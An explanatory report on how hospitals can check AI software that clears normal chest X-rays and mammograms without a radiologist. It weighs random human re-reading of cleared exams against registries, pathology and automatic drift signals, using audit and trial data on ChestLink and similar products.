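# Is human review of a sample the only dependable way to check AI that reads medical images alone?

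## What counts as ground truth when no radiologist reads the image

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) software to look for disease in X-rays, mammograms and other medical images. With most of these products, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting images, still reads every exam and writes the report. A few products report normal-looking exams themselves, with no human looking at the images. This is called autonomous reading, and the exams that the software reports as normal in this way are called cleared exams. Oxipit's ChestLink received the first European certificate for autonomous reading of chest X-rays, and Vara, a Berlin company, received one for screening mammograms in September 2026.

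The attraction is plain where radiologists are scarce. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the British shortfall at 30% and cite an estimate of 330,000 X-rays that have waited more than a month for a report. (British rules still require a human to sign each report, so autonomous reading remains illegal there.)

Anyone who lets software read medical images alone needs a reference standard, or ground truth, which is the finding used to judge whether the software's answer is right. Until now, this has usually been the radiologist's report.

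### How the report worked as a check

Software that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, marks each X-ray positive or negative. When a radiologist also reads the X-ray and writes a report, an auditor can later compare the two. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, gives a protocol for this. A text search picks out reports that mention pneumothorax and discards phrases such as "no pneumothorax". Each exam then falls into one of four groups: both found it, neither did, only the software did, or only the radiologist did. Where the two disagree, experts ideally review the exam and decide which was right, a step called adjudication. The counts yield sensitivity (the share of abnormal exams that the software marks positive) and specificity (the share of normal exams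 that it marks negative). If disagreement rose from 3% to 8% between two audits, the department would investigate.

Radiologists know that their reports contain errors. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, calls the report a surrogate for ground truth and warns that it may be a weaker label than those used in the original validation studies. The Royal College would rather use pathology or the patient's final outcome as ground truth. But the report has the practical advantage of already existing for every exam, whereas *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes retrospective expert review of records and images as prohibitively time-consuming.

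The radiologist also protected the patient. Brady and colleagues point out that with almost all approved products, the user typically catches the software's mistakes before the report is final. Autonomous reading removes both that safeguard and the radiologist's record of the exam. Nash and colleagues note that discrepancy audits, the usual quality check in radiology, stop being possible once radiologists no longer report the exams. This applies only to the exams the software clears, because radiologists still read every exam it flags.

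### Why a good trial result does not settle it

The software's accuracy can change after deployment, even if the hospital tested it thoroughly beforehand. This is called drift, and it can happen while the program stays the same because the images and patients change.

Scanner updates can change an AI's results. The Royal College describes a breast screening site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system's software tripled the share of exams the AI flagged for recall, to nearly 50%. Staff had to reset the AI's threshold for the new version. The screened population can change too. Jonas Muff, Vara's chief executive, gives the example of European programmes that are extending their screening ages, so the software is used on women of ages it may seldom have encountered before. Updates to the AI itself can also change its results. In another Royal College case, the old and new versions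 of a tool that measures lung nodules counted different numbers of nodules in 80% of scans, and in about 20% of patients the measured size differed enough to alter follow-up.

The mammography upgrade was easy to notice because it produced too many alarms, which made more work for people. If it had pushed the scores the other way, more women would have received a normal result, radiologists would have had shorter lists, and nobody would have had much reason to complain.

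### Where missed disease goes

Developers of autonomous software cautiously set its operating point, the score threshold below which it calls an exam normal. Nash and colleagues cite chest X-ray studies in which sensitivity exceeded 99% while specificity fell to between 28% and 67%. As a realistic example, suppose 10,000 patients have a chest X-ray, 2,000 of them have a relevant abnormality, and the software has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%.

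| | Abnormality present | Abnormality absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags the exam, a radiologist reads it | 1,980 | 4,000 | 5,980 |
| Software clears the exam, nobody reads it | 20 | 4,000 | 4,020 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

The miss rate, meaning the share of cleared exams that actually show a relevant abnormality, is 20 in 4,020, or 0.5%. If drift lowers the sensitivity to 95%, the software misses 100 patients instead of 20, and the miss rate rises to 2.4%. Radiologists would see little sign of this fivefold rise in missed disease, because they would receive 5,900 flagged exams instead of 5,980, and 32% of those would show disease instead of 33%.

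Verification bias is the distortion that arises when only people with a positive result get the test that reveals the truth. A department that checked only its flagged exams would find 1,980 abnormal ones, see that the software had flagged all 1,980, and compute a sensitivity of 100%. After the drift it would find 1,900 out of 1,900, again 100%. The "simple audit" in the Royal College's guidance has the same limitation, because staff check only the exams that the AI marked positive. That is a reasonable check on false alarms. The guidance also has a deeper audit for misses, but it works by searching radiologists' reports, and exams cleared by the AI have no such reports.

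Reading a random sample of the cleared exams avoids this problem. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain one missed abnormality on average before the drift and about five after it, an increase a department could plausibly notice. Rarer misses require larger samples. If readers find no misses in *n* exams, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so showing a miss rate under one in a thousand takes about 3,000 exams with no misses. Much of the appeal of the alternatives is that they require less reading.

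### Three positions

The name for the practice of reading a share of cleared exams after autonomous reading has begun is residual human review. People disagree about how much depends on it, and the claim comes in three strengths:

- Strong: residual human review is the only dependable reference.
- Moderate: it is a necessary part of a dependable reference, which also needs other evidence.
- Weak: it is dispensable, because outcome data and automatic monitoring suffice.

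Professional bodies come closest to claiming that only human review can dependably check AI that reads images alone. The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists has asked its members to supervise such tools closely and continuously, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. Two American societies earlier told the Food and Drug Administration that the value of human interpretation "cannot currently be replaced", according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*. These bodies mostly object to letting software read alone in the first place, and say little about why a biopsy or a cancer registry could not serve as the check if it did.

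Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random selection of the chest X-rays that the AI has called normal. They also want national and local systems for reporting adverse events, but consider these insufficient alone because staff report few problems with medical devices. Underreporting is worse for X-rays the AI has cleared, because somebody has to discover the missed disease, remember the old X-ray and connect the two before they can report anything.

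Brady and colleagues argue that robust continuous monitoring must be in place before any autonomous deployment. They imagine intermittently comparing a fixed number of randomly sampled cases with ground truth, but don't specify whether a radiologist would provide it. They warn that with any after-the-fact check, the software may give wrong results for some time before there are enough data to prove it. To detect problems earlier, they suggest testing whether incoming images resemble the training data and comparing one AI model's answers with those of others.

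The main factual dispute is whether such early warning works yet. *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* (Carey) reports a debate at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, where the chest radiologist Warren Gefter said that autonomous AI would need highly reliable, real-time drift detection, and that such methods "do not exist currently". Gefter conceded that AI does well at narrow tasks, such as identifying normal chest X-rays. His opponent, Saurabh Jha, compared the chest X-ray to a white blood cell count, a data point that no pathologist re-verifies, and saw the radiologist's future role as quality control.

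Jha's comparison is good but incomplete. A laboratory can test most of the chain from specimen to result by running a control sample of known concentration through its analyser. A hospital can similarly re-run stored X-rays with known answers, which would reveal a bad update to the AI but not problems caused by a new scanner, because the stored images came from the old one.

The weak version also has published defenders. Muff argues that Vara's monitoring system makes autonomous reading safe. The system tracks technical signals and cancer detection rates, and returns a site to full human reading when they go outside set limits. Vara also uses biopsy results and a link to the cancer registry. In *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, Murphy quotes researchers from Córdoba who say automated image-quality control and continuous surveillance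 are necessary if radiologists are to stop reviewing a large share of exams.

The more academic case comes from Venugopal, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026), in *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology*. They recommend keeping a human "on the loop", someone who supervises the system and steps in on an alert, and they rely on signals that need no immediate ground truth. One signal is stability over time. Another is divergence, a measure of how far the software's current outputs have moved from those at the start of deployment. If $q_i$ is the share of exams that fell in score band $i$ at the start, $p_i$ is the share now and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

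$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

The divergence is zero when nothing has changed. In the paper's illustration, a scanner receives a software update in week 6 and the divergence crosses its limit in week 7. Staff pause the AI and repair the image processing, and the scores are back to normal by week 10. An earlier abstract on the same idea, *Ensuring Real Time Reliability* (2024), instead measured the AI's divergence from two other AI models and treated closer agreement among them as a sign of higher accuracy.

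This can catch a large technical fault but may miss a gradual loss of sensitivity. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform on stored chest X-rays from two British hospital trusts, without routine ground truth. For each finding, they added up the differences between the software's actual outputs and those expected from the patient's age and sex, and checked whether the total passed a preset limit. They tuned this method to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive output. In the invented example above, the odds that the software flags an exam fall by about 3%. A method tuned to detect halving would almost certainly miss that, unless the lost cases were concentrated in one finding. Venugopal and colleagues keep some human review, using the software's own uncertainty to decide which cases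 people should look at first.

### Four tests for a reference

Any proposed replacement for the report, human or not, has to answer four questions:

- Coverage: does it reach cleared exams, or only flagged ones?
- Correctness: is its answer true?
- Timeliness: does it arrive soon enough to stop harm?
- Independence: could it share the AI's mistakes, or take them over?

Pathology often covers too few patients, because it exists only where somebody took a tissue sample, and few people with a normal result have had one taken. An outcome registry, a database of later diagnoses that staff can link to earlier exams, has much better coverage. Sweden's breast cancer register holds nearly all new diagnoses in the country, 98.5% of them entered within a year, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. But a cancer register records only cancers, so it cannot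 reveal a missed pneumonia.

Every candidate for ground truth has problems, including a radiologist's reading. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Some studies exclude every chronic change and others accept minor ones, so two competent readers may disagree about whether a cleared exam was a miss. They also worry that radiologists who see only abnormal images will lose their feel for normal ones. Patient outcomes are firmer facts, but a later cancer diagnosis doesn't establish that the cancer was visible on the image. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, re-examined the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with an interval cancer, one diagnosed after a negative screening exam and before the next was due. Even in retrospect, radiologists could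 see no sign of cancer in 68.9% of them. Counting all 119 as reading errors would overstate the number of errors about threefold.

A standard tied to patient outcomes can also depend on human judgement. In autonomous screening for diabetic eye damage, *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* ranks a "prognostic standard", which has a known relation to later loss of sight, above an ordinary reading centre's grade. Three human experts produced the grades behind that higher standard.

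Automatic signals are much faster than registries, which are the slowest source because a missed cancer has to grow, cause symptoms and reach a doctor before anyone can record it. If the 10,000 X-rays in the table were one month's work, each year the drift went unnoticed would add 960 missed patients. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists delay as one of the main reasons to estimate accuracy without true labels. According to the same review, labels borrowed from another model, or from the monitored model itself, can spread that model's bias. This is a problem of independence, because if two products overlook the same faint tumour, comparing their results won't reveal the error.

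Human readers aren't fully independent either, because everyone who reads a sample of cleared exams knows that the software called them all normal. Brady and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. One remedy would be to mix cleared exams, unmarked, into the ordinary worklist, much as Nash and colleagues suggest doing to keep radiologists in practice.

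In a study by Luis and colleagues, four trainee radiologists at one of the sites accepted or rejected the AI's findings over ten sessions. Their acceptance rate rose from about 70% to about 83%, according to the team's statistical model. Without ground truth, the researchers could not tell from agreement alone whether the trainees had learned when the software was reliable or had stopped checking as carefully.

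## Normal chest X-rays reported by ChestLink without a radiologist

Hospitals first faced these problems in practice with ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. It builds on the company's older product ChestEye, which looks for 75 kinds of abnormality, including tuberculosis and fluid in the lungs. According to *AI Enters the Radiology Department*, ChestLink writes a report if it finds none of the 75, and otherwise forwards the X-ray to a radiologist. The software is set to be cautious. In a test on 10,000 primary care X-rays from the Finnish city of Oulu, it recognised only 36.4% of the normal ones as normal, and the researchers found nothing critical among the abnormalities it missed, according to Oxipit (2022).

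ChestLink received its European certificate, the CE mark, in March 2022, in risk class IIb (the second highest of four). Oxipit advertises a sensitivity of 99.9%. The Finnish test gave 99.8%, and a Danish study gave 99.1% (Morton, 2023, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). At these sensitivities, ChestLink would miss one, two and nine of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays, respectively.

Oxipit introduces ChestLink in stages. The software first runs on X-rays from the hospital's archive to show what share it could report. It then works in the background on new exams while radiologists report them as usual, and staff from Oxipit and the hospital analyse the mismatches. It issues reports alone only after this stage. Before certification, pilot sites ran it under supervision for more than a year, on over 500,000 X-rays, according to *First autonomous AI medical imaging application reads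 chest X-rays without radiologist involvement*.

Periodic audits continue in the autonomous stage, and hospitals get an analytics page with daily summaries of what ChestLink has reported. Staff can use the page to trace which exams ChestLink cleared, but not to tell whether it was right, so an audit at this stage depends on somebody re-reading some of those exams.

The city polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, which takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year, chose ChestLink in September 2022. According to Oxipit's *Kaunas city polyclinic picks ChestLink to speed up preventative health checks* (2022), ChestLink could report 26% of X-ray studies. At that rate, it would report roughly 30,000 exams a year that no radiologist would read. ChestLink appealed to the clinic because healthy patients could go home without waiting for a report. Unilabs, a large diagnostics company, chose Oxipit's chest X-ray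 software for its European network in February 2025, according to Sorainen, the law firm that advised Oxipit on the deal.

Other hospitals have taken smaller steps. Oxipit (2025) announced that the Norwegian hospital trust Vestre Viken started a pilot to evaluate ChestLink in June 2025. A hospital in Limassol, Cyprus, compared three vendors on more than 700 cases and chose Oxipit for semiautonomous reporting, in which the software fills in a draft, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *German Medical Institute selects Oxipit for chest x-ray AI*.

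### An audit of old X-rays in Birmingham

The main British evidence on ChestLink comes from University Hospital Birmingham, where a team ran it on X-rays that staff had reported years earlier. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* reports figures that Sonam Vadera, a medical student, prepared for a radiology conference in December 2024. The team used text-analysis software to sort 82,761 reports into normal and abnormal. Clinicians had called 37,048 of the X-rays normal, and ChestLink classified 9,821 of these (26.5%) as normal. In 426 cases (4.3%), ChestLink classified an X-ray as normal although the clinician had reported an abnormality. The team considered 15 of those (0.15%) clinically significant.

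Aditya Kale, the radiologist who led the audit, described a larger set in an interview that Oxipit published. About 140,000 X-rays from 2018 were within ChestLink's scope, and it cleared just under 15,000 of them, roughly a tenth of the workload. The rate of disagreement with the original reports was again about 4%, and it fell to 1% after a consultant radiologist had reviewed the X-rays. (Kale gave the 4% as a share of all 140,000, but it matches the earlier figure, which was a share of the cleared exams.)

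ChestLink's miss rate in Birmingham was 4% judged against the old report, 1% judged against the consultant's second look, and 0.15% counting only the misses that would have mattered clinically. For 15,000 cleared exams, that means 600, 150 or about 20 patients. All three rates come from the same ChestLink answers, judged by different standards.

If a consultant reviews only the exams where ChestLink and the old report disagree, the count of misses can fall but not rise. Some apparent misses turn out not to be misses, but nobody looks again at the exams that both ChestLink and the original reader called normal.

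Kale stressed one advantage of using an archive, which is that the records already contain each patient's later history. The team was modelling what would have happened to patients if ChestLink had missed a diagnosis. Kale thought going straight to full deployment might be too big a step and wanted a period of shadow operation first. Asked about national use, he warned that any errors would multiply if the whole health service adopted the product.

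### Why British rules still require a person

A good audit result would not have been enough for Birmingham to switch to autonomous reading. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations, which govern medical uses of X-rays in Britain, require the employer to ensure that somebody records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. They assign the work to three roles: a referrer who requests the exam, a practitioner who decides that the radiation dose is justified, and an operator who carries out practical tasks. Practitioners and operators must have adequate training.

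The regulations don't give software any of these roles. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, last updated in September 2024, classes image-reading software as equipment that assists a trained operator and "cannot be used autonomously". This guidance isn't binding, and only a court could settle what the regulations mean. But the Care Quality Commission, which enforces them in England, reads them the same way. According to its *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations (IR(ME)R)*, only qualified and trained human operators can be responsible for the clinical evaluation. Since the regulations concern ionising radiation and not AI, this barrier doesn't exist for ultrasound or MRI.

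There is also a medical reason to involve a person, because a report should cover what the findings mean for the patient, as Nash and colleagues point out. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and software that doesn't take the referral into account won't suggest one. Nash and colleagues also expect data-protection law to give patients a right to opt out of autonomous reporting. Patients may well use it, since in a survey they cite, 80% supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. Radiologists would then see some normal X-rays again, but not a random sample of them.

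*UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025), which ChestLink's maker, Oxipit, wrote after a British imaging conference, argued that the concerns seem to fade if a radiologist can sign off the automatic report and a robust quality-assurance process is in place. A signature might satisfy the regulations, but the software would no longer be reading alone. Any added safety would depend on how carefully the radiologist looked before signing, and a long list of drafts that are almost all correct doesn't encourage careful looking.

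The rules may change. In September 2026 an expert commission on healthcare AI, set up by Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published recommendations that include continuous, real-world monitoring of AI devices throughout their use, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026). The government's response was to follow separately, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

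### Many diseases and no common registry

Chest X-rays are probably the strongest case for human review, because so little else would show that a normal report was wrong. A screening mammogram targets one disease, which a cancer registry records, but a chest X-ray may show pneumonia, a tumour, heart failure, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or a misplaced tube. ChestEye's list has 75 entries, and a product from the company Annalise can detect up to 124 findings, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

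Most findings the software misses leave no trace in any database that a hospital could link to its X-rays. A patient whose pneumonia it missed may recover, get antibiotics from a family doctor or go to a different hospital, and none of these would lead anyone back to the original X-ray. A hospital can search its own records for cleared patients who had a chest CT within a few weeks, which takes little effort and is worth doing. But the search finds only patients whose doctors stayed worried despite a normal report, so it is subject to verification bias.

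LungIMPACT, a recent British trial, gives an idea of how far patient outcomes can be used to check AI. It tested whether patients with lung cancer get a diagnosis sooner if AI moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue, and found that they did not (the median was 44 days against 46). *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that the trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five hospital trusts between July 2023 and December 2024, with follow-up until June 2025. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients during the study. The AI and the radiologists disagreed on 30% of the X-rays, and experts carried out 28,000 reviews of these disagreements, according to UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust of the trial's principal investigator. Even a well-funded trial with planned follow-up could therefore draw on patient outcomes for only one disease,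 in well under 1% of its patients, and it relied on experts to judge more generally who was right about an X-ray.

Radiologists don't always agree with each other either. In *Robustness of an Artificial Intelligence Solution for Diagnosis of Normal Chest X-Rays*, Dyer, Smith and colleagues (2022) had two consultant radiologists independently read each of 4,060 X-rays, and a third decide when they differed. The first two agreed on whether an X-ray was normal 82% of the time, but on the full list of findings only 54% of the time. The study came from Behold.ai, which makes a competitor to ChestLink. The study's definition of normal was strict (even a pacemaker counted as abnormal), which probably explains some of the disagreement.

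### A year of silent testing in five hospitals

Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, tested how Annalise's product, rather than ChestLink, picked out normal chest X-rays. They ran a 12-month silent trial at five NHS hospital sites, in which the software analysed real patients' exams as they arrived but its answers played no part in their care, so the radiologists' reports remained a separate opinion.

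The software processed 63,083 adult chest X-rays and classified 50,661 (80%) as abnormal and 12,422 (20%) as normal. Measured against the radiologists' reports, its sensitivity was 97% and its specificity was 35%. Of the X-rays it classified as normal, 94% also had a normal report and roughly 750 did not.

The team then checked which disagreements were real. As in Birmingham, text-analysis software had sorted the reports into normal and abnormal, and it had misclassified the report in 412 of the discrepant cases. Experts reviewed the rest and found 31 clinically significant misses, mostly subtle lesions or lesions that overlapped with other structures.

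Storey and colleagues report a significant-miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 X-rays, which fairly describes the risk to an average patient who has an X-ray. The same 31 misses are 0.25% of the 12,422 exams that no radiologist would have read, a rate five times as high and more useful for judging autonomous reading. The corresponding rate for ChestLink in Birmingham was 0.15%. These rates don't show which product is better, because the products read X-rays from different patients and different reviewers judged which misses were significant.

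Both figures are probably too low, because neither team's review could find a lesion that the radiologist had also missed. In the data from Dyer and colleagues, the software wrongly cleared 28 abnormal X-rays, and each time exactly one of the two first readers had also called the X-ray normal. If only one of those readers had written a report, as happens in routine work, comparing the software's results with that report would have exposed about half of the misses. If the same held for clinically significant misses in the silent trial, the true number would be nearer 60, or 0.5% of the exams the software called normal. That is a guess from a small number of mostly minor findings, but subtle lesions are the kind that both radiologists and software overlook.

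A silent trial is good evidence about the software only up to the day it goes live.

### How much a random sample can detect

After that day, radiologists can re-read some of the cleared exams. American law sets the share of negative cervical smears that laboratories must re-read. A hospital choosing its own share for chest X-rays would want to know how much it can learn from re-reading a given number of them.

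Suppose the software clears 20,000 X-rays a year and 0.3% of them are misses, a little more than in the silent trial. That makes 60 missed patients a year. If radiologists re-read a random 1,000 of the cleared exams and make no mistakes, they will find 3 misses on average. The other 57 patients stay undiscovered, so the sample checks the software but does little for the patients the software has already missed.

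The number found will vary by chance. If the expected number is $\lambda$, the probability of finding exactly $k$ misses is approximately

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

With $\lambda = 3$, reviewers will find 5 or more misses in almost one year out of five, even though nothing has changed. If the hospital stopped the software each time, staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. The hospital might therefore act only on 7 or more misses, which happens by chance in 3% of years, but it would then overlook some real deterioration. If the miss rate has doubled, reviewers expect 6 misses and have only a 39% chance of finding 7 or more. If it has tripled, they expect 9 and have a 79% chance.

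| Exams re-read in a year | Alarm at | False alarm (rate still 0.3%) | Alarm if rate doubles | Alarm if rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 misses | 3% | 39% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 6 misses | 8% | 55% | 88% |
| 3,000 | 15 misses | 4% | 79% | over 99% |

Lowering the alarm threshold to 6 misses helps a little but more than doubles the false alarms. Reading more exams helps much more, but 3,000 exams is 15% of all those the software cleared, and reading them uses up a noticeable part of the time it saved.

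The probabilities in the table apply after a full year. The hospital re-reads about 83 exams a month and expects one miss every four months, so one month's result is nearly useless. If the miss rate tripled on the first of January, the hospital would find the seventh miss after about nine months on average. By then the software would have missed about 140 patients, compared with 47 at the original rate.

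Reviewing a sample of 1,000 is a decent way to catch a sudden, large failure but a poor way to catch slow drift. If a scanner upgrade made 5% of the cleared exams wrong, reviewers would find about four misses a month and reach seven in less than two months.

Even if re-reading 300 exams finds no misses, the miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, by the 3/*n* limit mentioned earlier (the rule of three). A 1% miss rate would produce no misses in 300 exams about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). At 20,000 cleared exams a year, that rate would mean 200 missed patients, more than three times the number the hospital had assumed.

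A sample's power to detect a change depends on the number of exams that people re-read and hardly at all on the share of all exams, so hospitals that use the same software could divide the work. If ten hospitals of this size each re-read 300 exams a year, their combined 3,000 would be enough to notice if a new version of the software had doubled the miss rate everywhere. They would be much less likely to notice a problem at one hospital. If the miss rate tripled at a single site because of its scanner, the expected number of misses across all ten would rise only from 9 to about 11.

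## A Danish study of how often hospital readers are wrong

The calculations for re-reading cleared exams assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. A Danish test of ChestLink gives an idea of how often real radiologists do. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, collected chest X-rays that four hospitals in the Copenhagen region had taken of 1,529 adults in January 2020. They ran the software on the images, classified the original hospital reports as normal or abnormal, and compared both with a panel's verdict.

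Two chest radiologists labelled every X-ray, and a third decided where they differed. None of them saw the software's answers, according to *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The panel labelled each X-ray normal, "unremarkable" (showing something trivial, such as an extra rib or mild wear in the spine), remarkable or critical. Everything except normal counted as abnormal, which made 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, including 617 that were critical.

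| | ChestLink | Hospital reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays called abnormal | 99.1% (1,090 of 1,100) | 72.3% (779 of 1,078) |
| Critical X-rays called abnormal | 99.8% (616 of 617) | 93.5% (558 of 597) |
| Normal X-rays called normal | 28.0% (120 of 429) | 91.8% |

(The totals for the reports are smaller because the team left out 22 reports that said too little to classify.)

The hospitals' radiology reports passed more than a quarter of the abnormal X-rays as normal, but 190 of those 299 X-rays showed only trivial findings, which the study counted as abnormal and these hospitals don't routinely mention. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the researchers thought they had probably underestimated the reports' sensitivity. They also rejected a direct comparison between the software and the radiologists,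 because ChestLink achieved its sensitivity by flagging 72% of the normal X-rays. A radiologist could also catch more abnormal X-rays by flagging that many normal ones, but the reports would be of little use.

The other 109 misses are harder to excuse, and 39 of them were critical. Hospital readers reported about 690 X-rays as normal, so roughly one in 18 of those showed something critical. ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, one of which was critical. With so few cleared exams, its true rate of critical misses could plausibly be as high as 4%.

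ChestLink's one critical miss was the X-ray of a 44-year-old man with chest pain and shortness of breath. It showed a very faint pneumonia, which a CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) confirmed. The hospital's report had also described the X-ray as normal, so an auditor comparing ChestLink with the report would have counted the software as correct. The error was identified only through the panel's reading.

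The Danish study is old for this field, and larger ones have followed. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that sorts chest X-rays by itself in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, and put its overall sensitivity at 97.8%. They rated the Danish study at high risk of bias, partly because its hospital patients were sicker than the general population. The silent trial by Storey and colleagues included about 40 times as many X-rays as the Danish study, but its review could not have caught a finding that both the software and the hospital reader missed, like the Danish pneumonia.

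### Whose misses were worse

Plesner's group then asked whether the findings that software and radiologists miss are equally serious. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) used X-rays of 1,961 patients from January 2020, again from four Danish hospitals. This time trivial findings counted as normal, and the sensitivity of the hospital reports was 87.2%, compared with 72.3% in the earlier study. The sample was also different, but the new definition of normal probably explains most of the increase.

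The software, a commercial product that the team used outside its approved purpose, gave each X-ray a score. The researchers then chose a cutoff at which the software missed exactly as many X-rays as the reports did, 158 out of 1,231. One chest radiologist graded every miss without knowing whether the software or the report had made it. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a miss was critical if he would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked whether the doctor already knew, or explicitly asked for follow-up imaging. It was clinically significant if he would have expected the doctor to act on it.

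| Grade of the miss | Software | Hospital reports |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 | 14 |
| Clinically significant | 51 | 44 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 158 | 158 |

At the same sensitivity, the software made almost twice as many critical misses as the reports, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Plesner thought this was probably because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's situation and the software doesn't. The software's rate of critical misses fell to the reports' level only at a sensitivity of 95.4% or more. This was still workable, since even at 98% sensitivity the software could clear 53% of the unremarkable X-rays.

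Two programs with the same miss rate among cleared exams can therefore differ a lot in safety, and an audit that only counts misses won't show the difference. Someone has to grade the misses, and in this study one person did this with access to the patients' earlier X-rays.

### Report, reviewer and panel

A reference standard provided by radiologists may be a routine report, a single reviewer's reading or an expert panel's reading. A routine report is one radiologist's opinion, written for the doctor who asked for the X-ray, and it leaves out what that doctor doesn't need. A single reviewer reads the image again later to check the first answer. On an expert panel, several specialists read the image separately and then settle their differences. Studies like the Danish ones compare software with a panel, but a hospital that re-reads a thousand cleared exams a year will normally have to rely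 on single reviewers.

Estimates of how often routine reports are wrong depend heavily on who checks them. The company Aidoc had specialists grade reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without telling them which reports radiologists had written with help from its AI. Of the chest X-ray reports written without that help, 4.8% contained a discrepancy that probably mattered clinically, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* (2024), Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues, one of whom works for Oxipit, used software to compare finished reports with the images, and a radiologist then reviewed the discrepancies. The team confirmed clinically relevant misses in only 0.1% of 25,104 X-rays, according to the European Society of Radiology's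 summary, *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*.

| Who checked the routine reports | What counted as an error | Share of all chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Panel (Plesner and colleagues) | Any abnormality missed | 20% |
| The same panel | Critical abnormality missed | 2.6% |
| Panel, then one grader (the 2024 follow-up) | Missed finding that called for action | 3.0% |
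| Specialists grading the reports (Aidoc's study) | Discrepancy likely to matter clinically | 4.8% |
| One radiologist, only where software disagreed with the report (Topff and colleagues) | Clinically relevant miss | 0.1% |

The hospitals and patients differed, but checking only the reports the software disputed is also a much narrower test than a fresh look at every image.

Panels are more consistent than single readers, though less so than their reputation suggests. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021) had two separate panels judge the same 1,100 chest X-rays from Indian hospitals. Three radiologists from each panel first read every image alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the labels are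 no more reliable than chance.

| Finding | Two single readers | Two panels, majority vote | Two panels, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Discussion helped most with fractures and oedema. Fractures are mainly hard to detect, and once one reader points out the crack, the others agree. With oedema, readers mainly differ over where to set the threshold. Nodules combine both problems with doubt about what the shadow is, and two panels of three radiologists still agreed poorly on them after discussion. This is a problem for audits of cleared exams, because a small nodule may be an early cancer. The two panels also reached opposite conclusions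 about one suspected pneumothorax after discussing it.

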